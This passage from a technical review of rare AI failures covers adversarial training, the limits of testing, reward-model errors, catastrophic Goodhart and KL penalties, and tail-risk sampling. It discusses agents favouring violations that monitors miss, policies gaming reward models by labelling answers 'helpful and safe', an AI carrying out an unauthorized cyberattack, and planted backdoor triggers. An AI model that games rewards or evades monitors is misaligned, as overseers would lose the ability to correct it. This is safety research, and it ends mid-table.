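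Uesato and colleagues trained a *failure predictor*, a network that estimates how likely the agent is to fail from a given start. The network can't learn this from an agent that almost never fails, so they used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and failed more often. They expected the weak and strong versions to struggle with similar tracks and poses. The predictor may greatly overestimate how often the final agent fails, but the search uses only its ranking of the starts.

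The search draws 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, runs the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this until the agent fails. The table gives the expected effort needed to find one failure for the median agent out of five.

| Task | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes (2.7 hours) | 5 episodes (1.1 minutes) |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes (77 hours) | 33 episodes (6 minutes) |

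Training the predictor took about 5 minutes for Driving and 70 for Humanoid. Including that time, the search was still 27 times as fast on Driving and 61 times as fast on Humanoid.

Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This found a failure after about 10,000 episodes for the median Humanoid agent. One of the five agents no longer failed from any of the old starting conditions but still fell from others. It had learned to handle the cases in its training data without losing the underlying weakness, which is a risk for any method that trains on the failures it finds.

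The predictor can also guide importance sampling to estimate the failure rate. Uesato and colleagues proved that the best proposal distribution samples each starting condition in proportion to its natural frequency times the square root of its failure probability. If two equally common poses lead to falls 1 percent and 0.01 percent of the time, the first is sampled 10 times as often as the second, instead of 100 times. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent confidence took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 on Humanoid, and 750 instead of 11,000 on Driving. The search saved more because it can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind. If the predictor misses one kind of failure, few samples will include it, and the estimate will usually be too low.

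Uesato and colleagues then compared 50 versions of the Humanoid agent from different points in training. Reliability didn't improve steadily, so the last version was not a safe choice. They attribute this to failures being too rare to have much influence on training. In random tests, 36 of the 50 versions never failed, so those tests couldn't rank them. Testing with the predictor let the researchers select a version that was more than three times as reliable.

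The method works only if strong agents fail in much the same way as weak ones, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge, because weak agents can't provide examples of a failure that requires skill. The study was mainly about testing, but one result suggests that training on hard cases can help. Practicing on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test cut the Driving agents' failure rate about twentyfold.

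### Filtering injuries out of stories

No simple program can recognize every harmful sentence the way a simulator can detect a fall. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, took up Christiano's proposal to try adversarial training on language. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) describe a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth. They define a catastrophe as a fourth sentence that introduces or worsens an injury at least as serious as a bruise or cut.

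A language model trained on fan fiction proposed sentences, and a classifier estimated the probability that each one contained an injury. The system drew up to 100 sentences, stopping when the classifier accepted one. Human contractors served as the oracle, labeling examples. The classifier filtered the language model's outputs but did not train it, so it was not a learned critic. Ziegler and colleagues note that one could use the classifier to train the language model by reinforcement learning. It would then be a kind of reward model, and any blind spots would carry over.

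The training examples came from four sources:

| Source | Examples | Share that labelers judged injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Story excerpts with generated endings | 166,210 | 10% |
| Passages that contractors wrote to fool the classifier | 1,492 | 46% |
| Automatic paraphrases of those passages | 12,514 | 21% |
| Contractors' rewrites with a software tool | 4,904 | 62% |

The tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements. Contractors could write sentences the language model would be unlikely to produce, because Ziegler and colleagues wanted to prepare for future AI systems that might deliberately evade a filter. They trained a baseline classifier on the first source and three more classifiers that each added another source. Each added example replaced an ordinary one to keep the total the same.

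"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" used a very strict threshold, rejecting any sentence estimated to have more than about a 0.2 percent chance of describing an injury. This excluded roughly a quarter of harmless sentences but had almost no effect on quality. Human raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones more than 49 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

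Before filtering, 2.4 percent of sentences contained an injury. The table shows how often injuries remained after filtering.

| Classifier | Injuries missed in the test set | Estimated failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0030% | 0 to 0.0070% |
| Plus contractors' passages | 3 of 2,447 | 0.0049% | 0 to 0.0100% |
| Plus paraphrases | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0034% | 0 to 0.0080% |
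| Plus tool-assisted rewrites | 2 of 2,447 | 0.0022% | 0 to 0.0056% |

The baseline classifier, trained on ordinary labeled data and used with a strict threshold, reduced the rate of injuries about 800-fold without adversarial training. Adding adversarial examples made no measurable difference. Three classifiers missed the same number of injuries but have different estimated rates because some prompts carry more weight than others. If the classifier accepts only one in 50 continuations of a prompt, the system keeps drawing continuations until one is accepted, so an accepted continuation of that prompt has a weight of 50.

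Adversarial training made it harder to find failures deliberately. Ziegler and colleagues report that contractors with the tool took an average of 13 minutes to fool the baseline classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, they took 20 and 44 minutes. An earlier, informal experiment had suggested that the tool gave contractors a much larger, tenfold speedup. The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had fooled earlier ones. The rewrites that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that training had left old weaknesses in place rather than creating new ones.

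### The later assessment

In September 2022, Ziegler gave a more reserved account under the username dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The team had wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never produced an injury, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on random samples, and egregious failures remained. Ziegler regretted the positive tone of the team's original announcement.

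In one example, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool after the paper came out and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the passage a 0.10 percent probability of injury, low enough to accept it. The paper had reported that the remaining failures seemed milder after adversarial training, but this was based on one researcher's rating of ten examples per classifier.

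dmz offers several explanations. The classifier was small and hardly learned from the roughly 6,000 adversarial examples that people had written. At an ordinary threshold of 50 percent, it judged more than 99 percent of held-out rewrites to be harmless, even though most of them described injuries. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible, so they wrote borderline cases instead of blatant ones. Many also repeated the same tricks, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites. The classifier may have learned to recognize the style of these attacks, which would make it look more robust than it was.

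In the comments, Quintin Pope reported that GPT-3, a much larger model, recognized the exploding-eyes injury when prompted to work through the passage step by step. Nate Thomas, a coauthor of the paper, replied that this was unsurprising because the passage was built to fool a different model. A fair test would use the same tools to attack GPT-3.

Poor choices in this project could explain the results, so the team did not conclude that adversarial training can't work. dmz recommends training on the worst failures and retraining after many small batches of attacks. Future work could also use a different task. The injury classifier could fail simply by misunderstanding a sentence, whereas the AI catastrophes that most worried the team, such as hacking into a data center, require considerable skill. A model with that much skill should also be able to learn to avoid causing them.

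### What a test without failures can show

Setting (1 − *p*)^n, the chance of no failures in n independent trials, equal to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate *p* that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials. Its approximation, the *rule of three*, works because −ln 0.05 is very close to 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be one in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

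The baseline injury classifier accepted about 72,700 of its 100,033 test sentences. Even if it had missed no injuries, the rule of three would have bounded its failure rate only at about 0.004 percent, above the researchers' estimate of 0.003 percent. The test was therefore too small to show whether adversarial training had helped. Ziegler and colleagues add that the true uncertainty is probably larger than their intervals, because the sample may have left out a few misses with very large weights.

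The labels also limit what such a test can measure. The first two labelers disagreed on 391 of the test sentences, or 0.39 percent, and a third person settled those cases. If both labelers missed an injury, the test counted the sentence as harmless. With a failure rate of only 0.003 percent, even a few such mistakes would matter.

Even a rate of 0.002 percent would mean 20,000 injuries in a billion stories. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that such projections also depend on what counts as a failure, for example whether to include every answer the model should have refused to give.

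The rule applies only to trials that resemble actual use. The fan fiction test is weak evidence of how the filter would perform on news articles, or against users who try to get an injury past it. The test also would not cover a system that behaves differently once it detects that it is in use, a possibility that Ziegler and colleagues raise.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a clean test should change someone's beliefs. If a system produces harmful outputs at a rate of either one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it barely helps to distinguish them. A failed search by a good adversary can be much stronger evidence. If the search would succeed 90 percent of the time against an unsafe system and 10 percent against a safe one, a single failure cuts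 the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nine. Shifting the odds between the two rates in the first example by that much would take about 4,400 clean prompts. But if a search is equally likely to succeed against both kinds of system, its failure provides no evidence. Nobody knows how long contractors would need to fool an acceptably safe injury classifier, so it is hard to say how much safety the increase in that time from 13 to 26 minutes represents.

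Published results don't always include the information these calculations need. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that "0%" without a count or rounding rule may not mean zero failures. In one developer's report, a challenge counted as a success if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded, so neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts can simply serve as n.

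The rule of three also requires the number of trials to be fixed in advance. A tester who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good can become overconfident. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for open-ended testing that maintains an upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a new kind of failure. Testing can stop once the bound falls below a chosen threshold, and the method controls the risk of stopping too soon. Like the rule of three, its basic version assumes independent inputs from a single distribution.

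### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Researchers have since applied adversarial training to other systems, including reward models. Some have also tried to make failures easier to expose. Redwood's contractors had to write a complete passage for each one, and a person may never think of the right passage. *Latent adversarial training* instead alters a network's activations, the numbers that its inner layers compute from an input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

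Let f be the part of the network that turns an input x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an answer. Training minimizes the average over examples of

largest value of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), over all δ no larger than ε,

where y is the correct answer. For each example, an algorithm first searches for the small change δ that increases the loss the most. Training then adjusts the network to answer correctly despite that change. Casper and colleagues reason that inner layers represent concepts more compactly than raw text or pixels do, so it may be easier to trigger a failure there than to find an input that causes it. Some of the altered activations could never arise from a real input, however, so part of the training may guard against impossible cases.

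In one experiment, Casper and colleagues used Redwood's injury data and the same type of classifier to compare their method with adversarial changes to word embeddings, the numbers that represent words at the network's input. They measured how well each method balanced accuracy on ordinary text with accuracy on Redwood's human-written attacks, and their method's improvement was only 1.1 percent greater. On photographs, its improvement against unfamiliar attacks was 68 percent greater than that of ordinary adversarial training.

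They also planted *trojans*, hidden triggers that cause a specific error, and then trained the networks on data without the triggers to imitate a failure that developers don't know about. Latent training's improvement was 68 percent greater for one type of image trojan, but only 1.5 percent greater for another and 1.0 percent greater for trojans in the injury classifier. These experiments used deliberate attacks and planted triggers, so they don't show whether the method would reduce rare failures in ordinary use.

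Ordinary and latent adversarial training both sometimes backfired. Training an image classifier against small pixel changes usually made it more vulnerable to other attacks. Some versions of both methods also made a language model with trojans more likely to respond to its hidden trigger, even though the training data never included it.

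## Reward models that are accurate on average and wrong on rare responses

Redwood's injury classifier only filtered a language model's sentences, so the sentences it overrated got through about as often as the model wrote them. A reward model's mistakes can do more damage because the policy learns to produce whatever scores well. If a reward model overrates a kind of response that makes up one in 10,000 of its training examples, its measured accuracy hardly changes, but reinforcement learning may then make that kind of response the policy's most common.

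### Low error, high regret

In a summary of their paper for ICML, a machine learning conference, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) ask when an accurate reward model guarantees a good policy. They judge the policy by its *regret*:

regret = (best possible average reward − policy's average reward) / (best possible − worst possible).

Regret is measured in true reward and scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. By the paper's definition, a data distribution D is *safe* if every reward model with an average error of at most ε on D leads to a policy with regret below L. The error is the absolute difference between learned and true reward, as a fraction of the true reward's range.

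For example, suppose the best answers deserve 10 points and one kind of harmful answer, which makes up one in 10,000 answers in the data, deserves 0. A reward model scores everything else correctly but gives the harmful kind 11 points. Its average error is only 0.0011 points, or about 0.01 percent of the range, yet the policy that maximizes its scores always gives the harmful answer and has a regret of 1. In a test that compares pairs of answers from the same data, the mistake lowers accuracy by at most about 0.02 percentage points.

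The error can matter even if a policy doesn't reach the maximum. Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, would return the harmful kind 0.16 percent of the time with N = 16, 9.5 percent with N = 1,000 and 63 percent with N = 10,000.

Fluri and colleagues do have a positive result. If D gives every possible response some probability, there is always an ε small enough to make D safe. For a single prompt with a single answer, their bound reduces to

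ε < L × (probability of the rarest response in D) / √2.

If L is 10 percent and the rarest response has a probability of one in a million, the average error must be below about 0.00000007 of the reward range. Language models give many possible responses a probability far below one in a million. The general bound is within a factor of √2 of the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't help much.

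But if the developer fixes ε first, D is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least L and uses only responses that together make up less than ε of the data. Fluri and colleagues prove this by constructing a reward model that gives those responses the highest scores and is correct everywhere else. Its average error stays below ε because those responses are so rare in the data.

Collecting better data may only change which harmful responses are rare. A harmful answer can come in many styles, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are more than 1,000 styles that don't overlap, at least one must make up less than 0.1 percent of any dataset, so no dataset is safe when ε is 0.1 percent. Exact conditions for safety are known for the case without regularization, but checking them requires knowing the true reward, which the reward model is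 supposed to supply.

All of this is worst-case analysis, in which one bad reward model is enough to make a dataset unsafe, even if ordinary training would almost never produce it. For example, a reward model that has learned to penalize bomb-making instructions in English will probably penalize them in French too. Fluri and colleagues expect deep learning to do better than the worst case, and they call their results weak evidence that current alignment methods are too immature for high-stakes use.

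### What the KL penalty costs

Regularization, such as the KL penalty, improves the guarantee somewhat. The trained policy will have lower regret than the reference policy if the data cover every response, the reward model is accurate enough, and the reference isn't already the best policy under the penalized objective.

A weaker form of the negative result still holds with the penalty. For the policy to favor bad responses despite the penalty, the reward model has to overrate them by more, so they must be rarer for its average error to stay below ε. Fluri and colleagues proved a version for RLHF with the usual KL penalty. It applies if the reference policy gives every response some probability and every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to write. A reward model can then predict human choices almost perfectly on the reference policy's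 responses and still lead to a policy with high regret. Fluri and colleagues expect real language models to meet these conditions, since most of the possible responses to any prompt have a tiny probability.

Some arithmetic shows why the penalty is so weak here. The policy that maximizes average reward − β × KL gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp(score / β).

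Suppose a harmful response has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, and the reward model gives every other response the same, lower score. The table shows the harmful response's probability under the policy that maximizes the penalized objective.

| Score advantage | Advantage if β = 0.1 | Resulting rate | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | One in a billion | 0 |
| 6.9β | 0.69 points | One in a million | 0.000006 |
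| 16.1β | 1.61 points | 1% | 0.15 |
| 20.7β | 2.07 points | 50% | 9.7 |
| 25.3β | 2.53 points | 99% | 20.5 |

For the 1 percent row, the KL divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

The response has become ten million times as common, but the penalty is only 0.15β. The average score rises by 1 percent of the response's advantage, so the change increases the objective if the advantage is more than about 15β, or 1.5 points when β = 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 1.5-point gap means the reward model predicts that people will prefer the harmful response to an ordinary one about 82 percent of the time. This would be a serious error, but it adds less than two billionths of a point to the average error on the reference model's responses.

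Making the response even rarer under the reference does little to keep the final policy from producing it. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of rarity, so a response ten times rarer would need an extra advantage of only 2.3β to reach the same final rate. The reward model would also have a tenth as many relevant examples, and the error's effect on its average would shrink almost tenfold.

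The table describes the best policy for the objective, but training still has to find it. A response with a probability of one in a billion has only a 0.01 percent chance of appearing in 100,000 samples. Because the response is so rare, reward model training is unlikely to correct its inflated score, but policy training is also unlikely to reinforce it. This protection is weaker if somewhat similar responses also get inflated scores, because training makes those more common first, and the harmful response may become more likely along with them.

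Implementations also weaken the penalty when they clip the estimated KL term, a practice described in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). The paper attributes the trained policy's possible error to limited sampling, the reward model's mistakes (including those on the policy's new outputs), and the clipping. Clipping could matter particularly for rare responses. In the 1 percent row, the logarithm of the harmful response's probability ratio is about 16, so an implementation that capped this logarithm at 10 would penalize that response too little.

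### Light and heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that whether a KL penalty can work even in principle depends on how large a reward model's errors can get. In the paper, the learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for instance, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

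Their main theorem says that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some other policy has an average score as high as you like and a KL divergence from the reference as small as you like. The proof goes as follows:

1. Pick a high score t.
2. Raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t, where c is a constant, and scale down the rest.
3. The average score rises by at least about c, because responses worth more than t now appear c/t of the time.
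4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/chance of exceeding t under the reference). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and let c = 10.

| t | Chance under the reference | New chance | KL in nats | Rise in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | One in a million | 10% | 1.06 | About 15 |
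| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 | About 15 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | About 15 |

The trick doesn't work when the scores have a light tail. If the chance that a score exceeds t is exp(−t), raising the probability of scores above 1,000 to 1 percent requires a KL divergence of 9.9 nats, and raising the probability of scores above 1,000,000 to 0.001 percent requires about 10. Kwa and colleagues proved that with a light tail, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score.

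When the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values are light-tailed, learned reward can therefore rise without limit while true value is no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy in the last row of the table gives a response that the reward model vastly overrates once in 100,000 answers and is otherwise almost identical to the reference, so most tests would miss the problem.

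To find out whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Both had performed reasonably well on the RewardBench benchmark. The Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random token strings looked roughly normal and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

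Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used an optimization algorithm to search for strings that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and had a probability of about exp(−1,340) under the language model. Producing this string 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the language model and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

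This is moderately reassuring about unlimited inflation. But a sample of 16,000 texts gives little information about scores that occur less often than about one in 5,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. A kind of response is also far more common than one exact string, because it may have many wordings whose probabilities add up. Kwa and colleagues caution that light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and that future reward models might have heavier tails.

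Light tails are also not enough on their own. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the KL penalty produces ever higher true value if errors and true values are both light-tailed, true values have no upper limit, and errors are *independent* of true value. They think independence probably fails in practice. In one of their examples, true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0, and errors average zero at every level of true value, but only mediocre responses, with a true value between −1 and 1, have any error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from overrated mediocre responses, so selecting for them yields an average true value of zero. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) saw true quality fall during heavy optimization, even though the reward models Kwa and colleagues tested seemed light-tailed.

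### Bounded rewards and other penalties

A developer can rule out catastrophic Goodhart by bounding the reward. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, no error can exceed 10 points. But these bounds still allow the one-in-a-billion example, which needs an advantage of only 2 or 3 points when β is 0.1.

More generally, if the highest and lowest scores differ by B, the best policy for the penalized objective can make a response at most exp(B/β) times as common as under the reference. Keeping a one-in-a-billion response below one in a million would require B to be no more than 6.9β. The same limit would also stop training from making any good response more than 1,000 times as common.

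Bounding rewards can also discard information about severity. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent that has no incentive to consider huge gains or losses because its developers clip its rewards. Likewise, if −5 is the lowest score a response can get, a response that recommends a fatal dose might score the same as a rude one.

Later work seeks a better penalty without disputing the theorem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with a *Rényi divergence*, which puts more weight on large increases in probability. One version is the logarithm of the sum, over all responses, of (policy probability)² / (reference probability). Raising a response's probability from one in a billion to 1 percent gives a divergence of 11.5 nats by this measure, compared with 0.15 under KL. The paper proves that a fixed limit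 on Rényi divergence prevents unlimited inflation if the tails are *sub-Weibull*, a condition that allows some heavy tails but excludes power laws such as the 1/t³ example.

*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes another alternative to the KL penalty. This alternative provably increases true reward when developers have access to the reference policy, and it outperformed existing regularization methods in five environments, including RLHF. Both results concern average reward. Neither penalty can affect a response that training never samples, and both still depend on the reference policy being a good guide to acceptable behavior.

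### A reference model that only predicts people

The reference model in RLHF usually starts as a language model trained to predict human text. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that staying close to such a model protects much less than staying close to the people it imitates.

Part of the problem is that predictive training lowers KL(people ‖ model), which barely penalizes the model for giving a little probability to actions that people never take. A policy that copies such a model exactly has no KL penalty, but KL(policy ‖ people) is infinite.

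A good predictor should also leave some probability for such actions, because it can't be sure what people would do in an unfamiliar situation. Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealized and uncomputable predictor that considers every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that imitates people, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues reward. No amount of data from before the event favors one program over the other, because both fit it equally well. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the original's weight, or about a billionth. A policy that always followed the longer program after the event would then have a KL divergence of at most 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over its remaining lifetime.

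An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of this argument. The trained policy played a teacher in a conversation, the original Mixtral played the student, and a sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher when the student's replies sounded positive. Silence from the student earned a neutral score of 0.5. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

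With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty responses, and the student's replies were empty too. The policy used much of its budget on the first few empty responses. After those, Mixtral also predicted more empty responses, so continuing added almost no KL divergence. With 10 nats, the policy moved toward the same behavior but less successfully. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model to the 20-nat policy 89 percent of the time and to the 10-nat policy 85 percent of the time.

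A KL budget of 10 nats lets a model always do something that the reference does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering with silence. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't reduce the share of empty responses, and the share rose with a budget of 20 nats. They therefore advise developers to monitor a conversation's total KL divergence instead of the average per token, which was less than 0.1 nats here.

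The silent teacher is a much milder failure than the ones described in the theory. The experiment didn't test whether nearly optimal behavior is generally simple, which is an important step in the argument, and no real predictor performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen and colleagues also used a fixed budget because they couldn't get the usual penalty to work well in their setup. They propose using the imitator that asks for help when it is unsure as the reference. If that imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, limiting divergence from it also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Nobody has yet found a practical way to build such an imitator for large language models.

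A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* pointed out a more fundamental limitation of imitation, which is that it works only until someone wants an AI to do what its demonstrators can't. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a highly capable system achieves.

These theorems describe ideal optimizers, while practical training stops early and often uses bounded rewards, which is a fair objection to the most extreme predictions. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training unfolds, and that catastrophic Goodhart isn't the only possible result of a KL penalty. But developers need a warning sign to know when to stop early, and they usually watch average measures of quality, which would barely move if the frequency of a harmful response rose from one in a billion to one in 10,000.

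### When a violation pays

A penalty for breaking a rule has a similar weakness when the critic only sometimes notices. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyzes agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose reward when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. The motivating case is the Hugging Face incident, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorized cyberattack. In its simplest form, the analysis says that a violation increases expected reward when

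extra reward from the violation > chance of detection × penalty.

If an agent gains 1 point by breaking a rule and loses 100 when detected, breaking the rule raises its expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 1 percent. Halving the chance of detection cancels the effect of doubling the penalty.

Whether a penalty deters a kind of violation depends on the chance of detecting that kind, which an average can hide. Suppose a monitor catches 99 percent of all violations, but the 1 percent it misses all belong to one kind that it never recognizes. With a penalty of 100 points, training strongly discourages the other kinds, but the missed kind still gains the agent a point every time, however large the penalty. If the agent eventually commits only that kind, the detection rate falls from 99 percent to zero, even though the monitor hasn't changed.

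Larger penalties can also lose their effect when GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. *TAP* (2026) reports that most risky episodes still ended in a violation with penalties 4 or 8 times as large.

Baum adds that more training may make an agent better at avoiding the monitor and so reduce safety. Separate alignment training may not solve the problem, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in only one of them. Better monitors help, but they leave the incentive in place. The analysis describes what reward favors. It doesn't predict how often a particular agent will break a rule, because an agent that never tries a profitable violation in training gets no reward for it.

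### Evidence from reward models themselves

The worst-case results would matter less if reward models generalized well to unusual inputs. Recent tests suggest that their preferences are often fragile. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for changes that leave the substance of two responses intact but reverse a reward model's preference between them. It used three methods:

- In *paraphrasing*, GPT-4o reworded the parts of each response that most affected its score, and repeated this until the preference flipped.
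- In *pattern injection*, the researchers added a warning to the better response and a reassuring sentence to the worse one.
- In *backdoor* tests, they used reward models with deliberately corrupted training data, which reversed their preferences when a trigger word appeared in the prompt.

In one example, the reward model correctly preferred an answer that dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to August 2, 1776, over one that dated it to July 4. The preference reversed after the researchers added a sentence to the correct answer warning that it might be harmful or misleading, and one to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. A policy could learn to call its own answers helpful and safe, since this takes far less skill than making them so.

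The paper also tested two repairs on benchmarks for harmlessness and hallucination. Both use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One repair suppresses the features that the altered inputs activate unusually strongly, and the other learns a correction to the score. Both substantially reduced the number of wrong preferences without retraining the reward model.

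These tests are designed to find failures, so they show that blind spots exist but not how often ordinary responses trigger them. The same is true of the blind spots that Bukharin and colleagues found with Adv-RM, their method for training on such failures. Ordinary benchmarks can miss a blind spot entirely, because a rare kind of response might not appear in the test.

Jing Liu (2025), in *Circuit-Aware Reward Training*, proposes that reward models fail on rare inputs because the *circuits* (groups of neurons that work together) that specialize in those inputs get little training. These circuits would then give unreliable scores that a policy could exploit. Liu's proposed remedy is to find neurons that respond differently to rare and common inputs, confirm their role by altering their activity, and then train on new examples that activate the weakest circuits.

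This is a hypothesis, and Liu reports no experiments. The sparse autoencoder results lend it a little indirect support, because the inputs that reversed preferences activated distinctive features. But those inputs were altered versions of ordinary comparisons, so they don't show that reward models have separate circuits for rare cases. The method also needs a collection of rare inputs to compare with common ones. It might help with a kind of response that developers already know is underrepresented, but if nobody has collected examples of a kind, developers would first have to think of it.

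## Harmful answers that appear once in thousands of samples

Researchers can look for rare behaviors that training missed by asking the finished model the same question thousands of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small, safety-trained open-weight models this way with 313 harmful requests, such as one for a deceptive email to trick people into revealing their banking details. None of the requests contained a *jailbreak*, meaning wording designed to get around a model's safeguards.

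Angell and colleagues collected each model's greedy answer, produced by always choosing the most likely next token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. A second model, the *judge*, scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least 0.75.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
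|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the count rose from one request to 56. The two columns differ in decoding method as well as in the number of answers, so switching from greedy to random answers may explain part of the increase. But the share kept rising for every model as the number of random answers grew.

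These failures are rare, but more common than one in a million. An answer with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 63 percent chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples, compared with 1 percent for a one-in-a-million answer. The requests were explicitly for harmful answers, so the table doesn't measure how often ordinary users would receive one.

### Why the safety ranking changed

When Angell and colleagues drew few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more requests than Qwen2.5-7B. Such a reversal can happen when one model fails often on a few requests and the other fails rarely on many.

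Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 10 percent of the time to each of two requests out of 100 and never to the other 98. Model B gives a harmful answer once in 2,000 samples to each of 80 requests and never to the other 20.

| Answers per request | Model A: expected requests with a harmful answer | Model B: expected requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 2 | 3.9 |
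| 10,000 | 2 | 79.5 |

If users make all 100 requests equally often, model A produces five times as many harmful answers as model B, even though model B looks far worse after 10,000 samples. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer is a good measure of what a persistent person could eventually obtain. The average probability per request is more useful for estimating the total number of harmful answers, and its true value doesn't depend on how many samples a tester draws.

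### Importance sampling with a less safe model

Drawing 10,000 answers to 313 requests takes more than three million answers per model, and measuring one-in-a-million rates this way would take far more. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the cost. Their proposal model is a less safe version of the target, the model under test. They draw answers x from the proposal model and calculate

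estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × target(x) / proposal(x).

Here h(x) is 1 if the judge labels the answer x harmful and 0 otherwise, and target(x) and proposal(x) are the probabilities that the two models assign to x.

For example, suppose there are only three possible answers to a request:

| Answer | Target's probability | Proposal's probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 |
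| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 |
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.6 | Not needed, since h = 0 |

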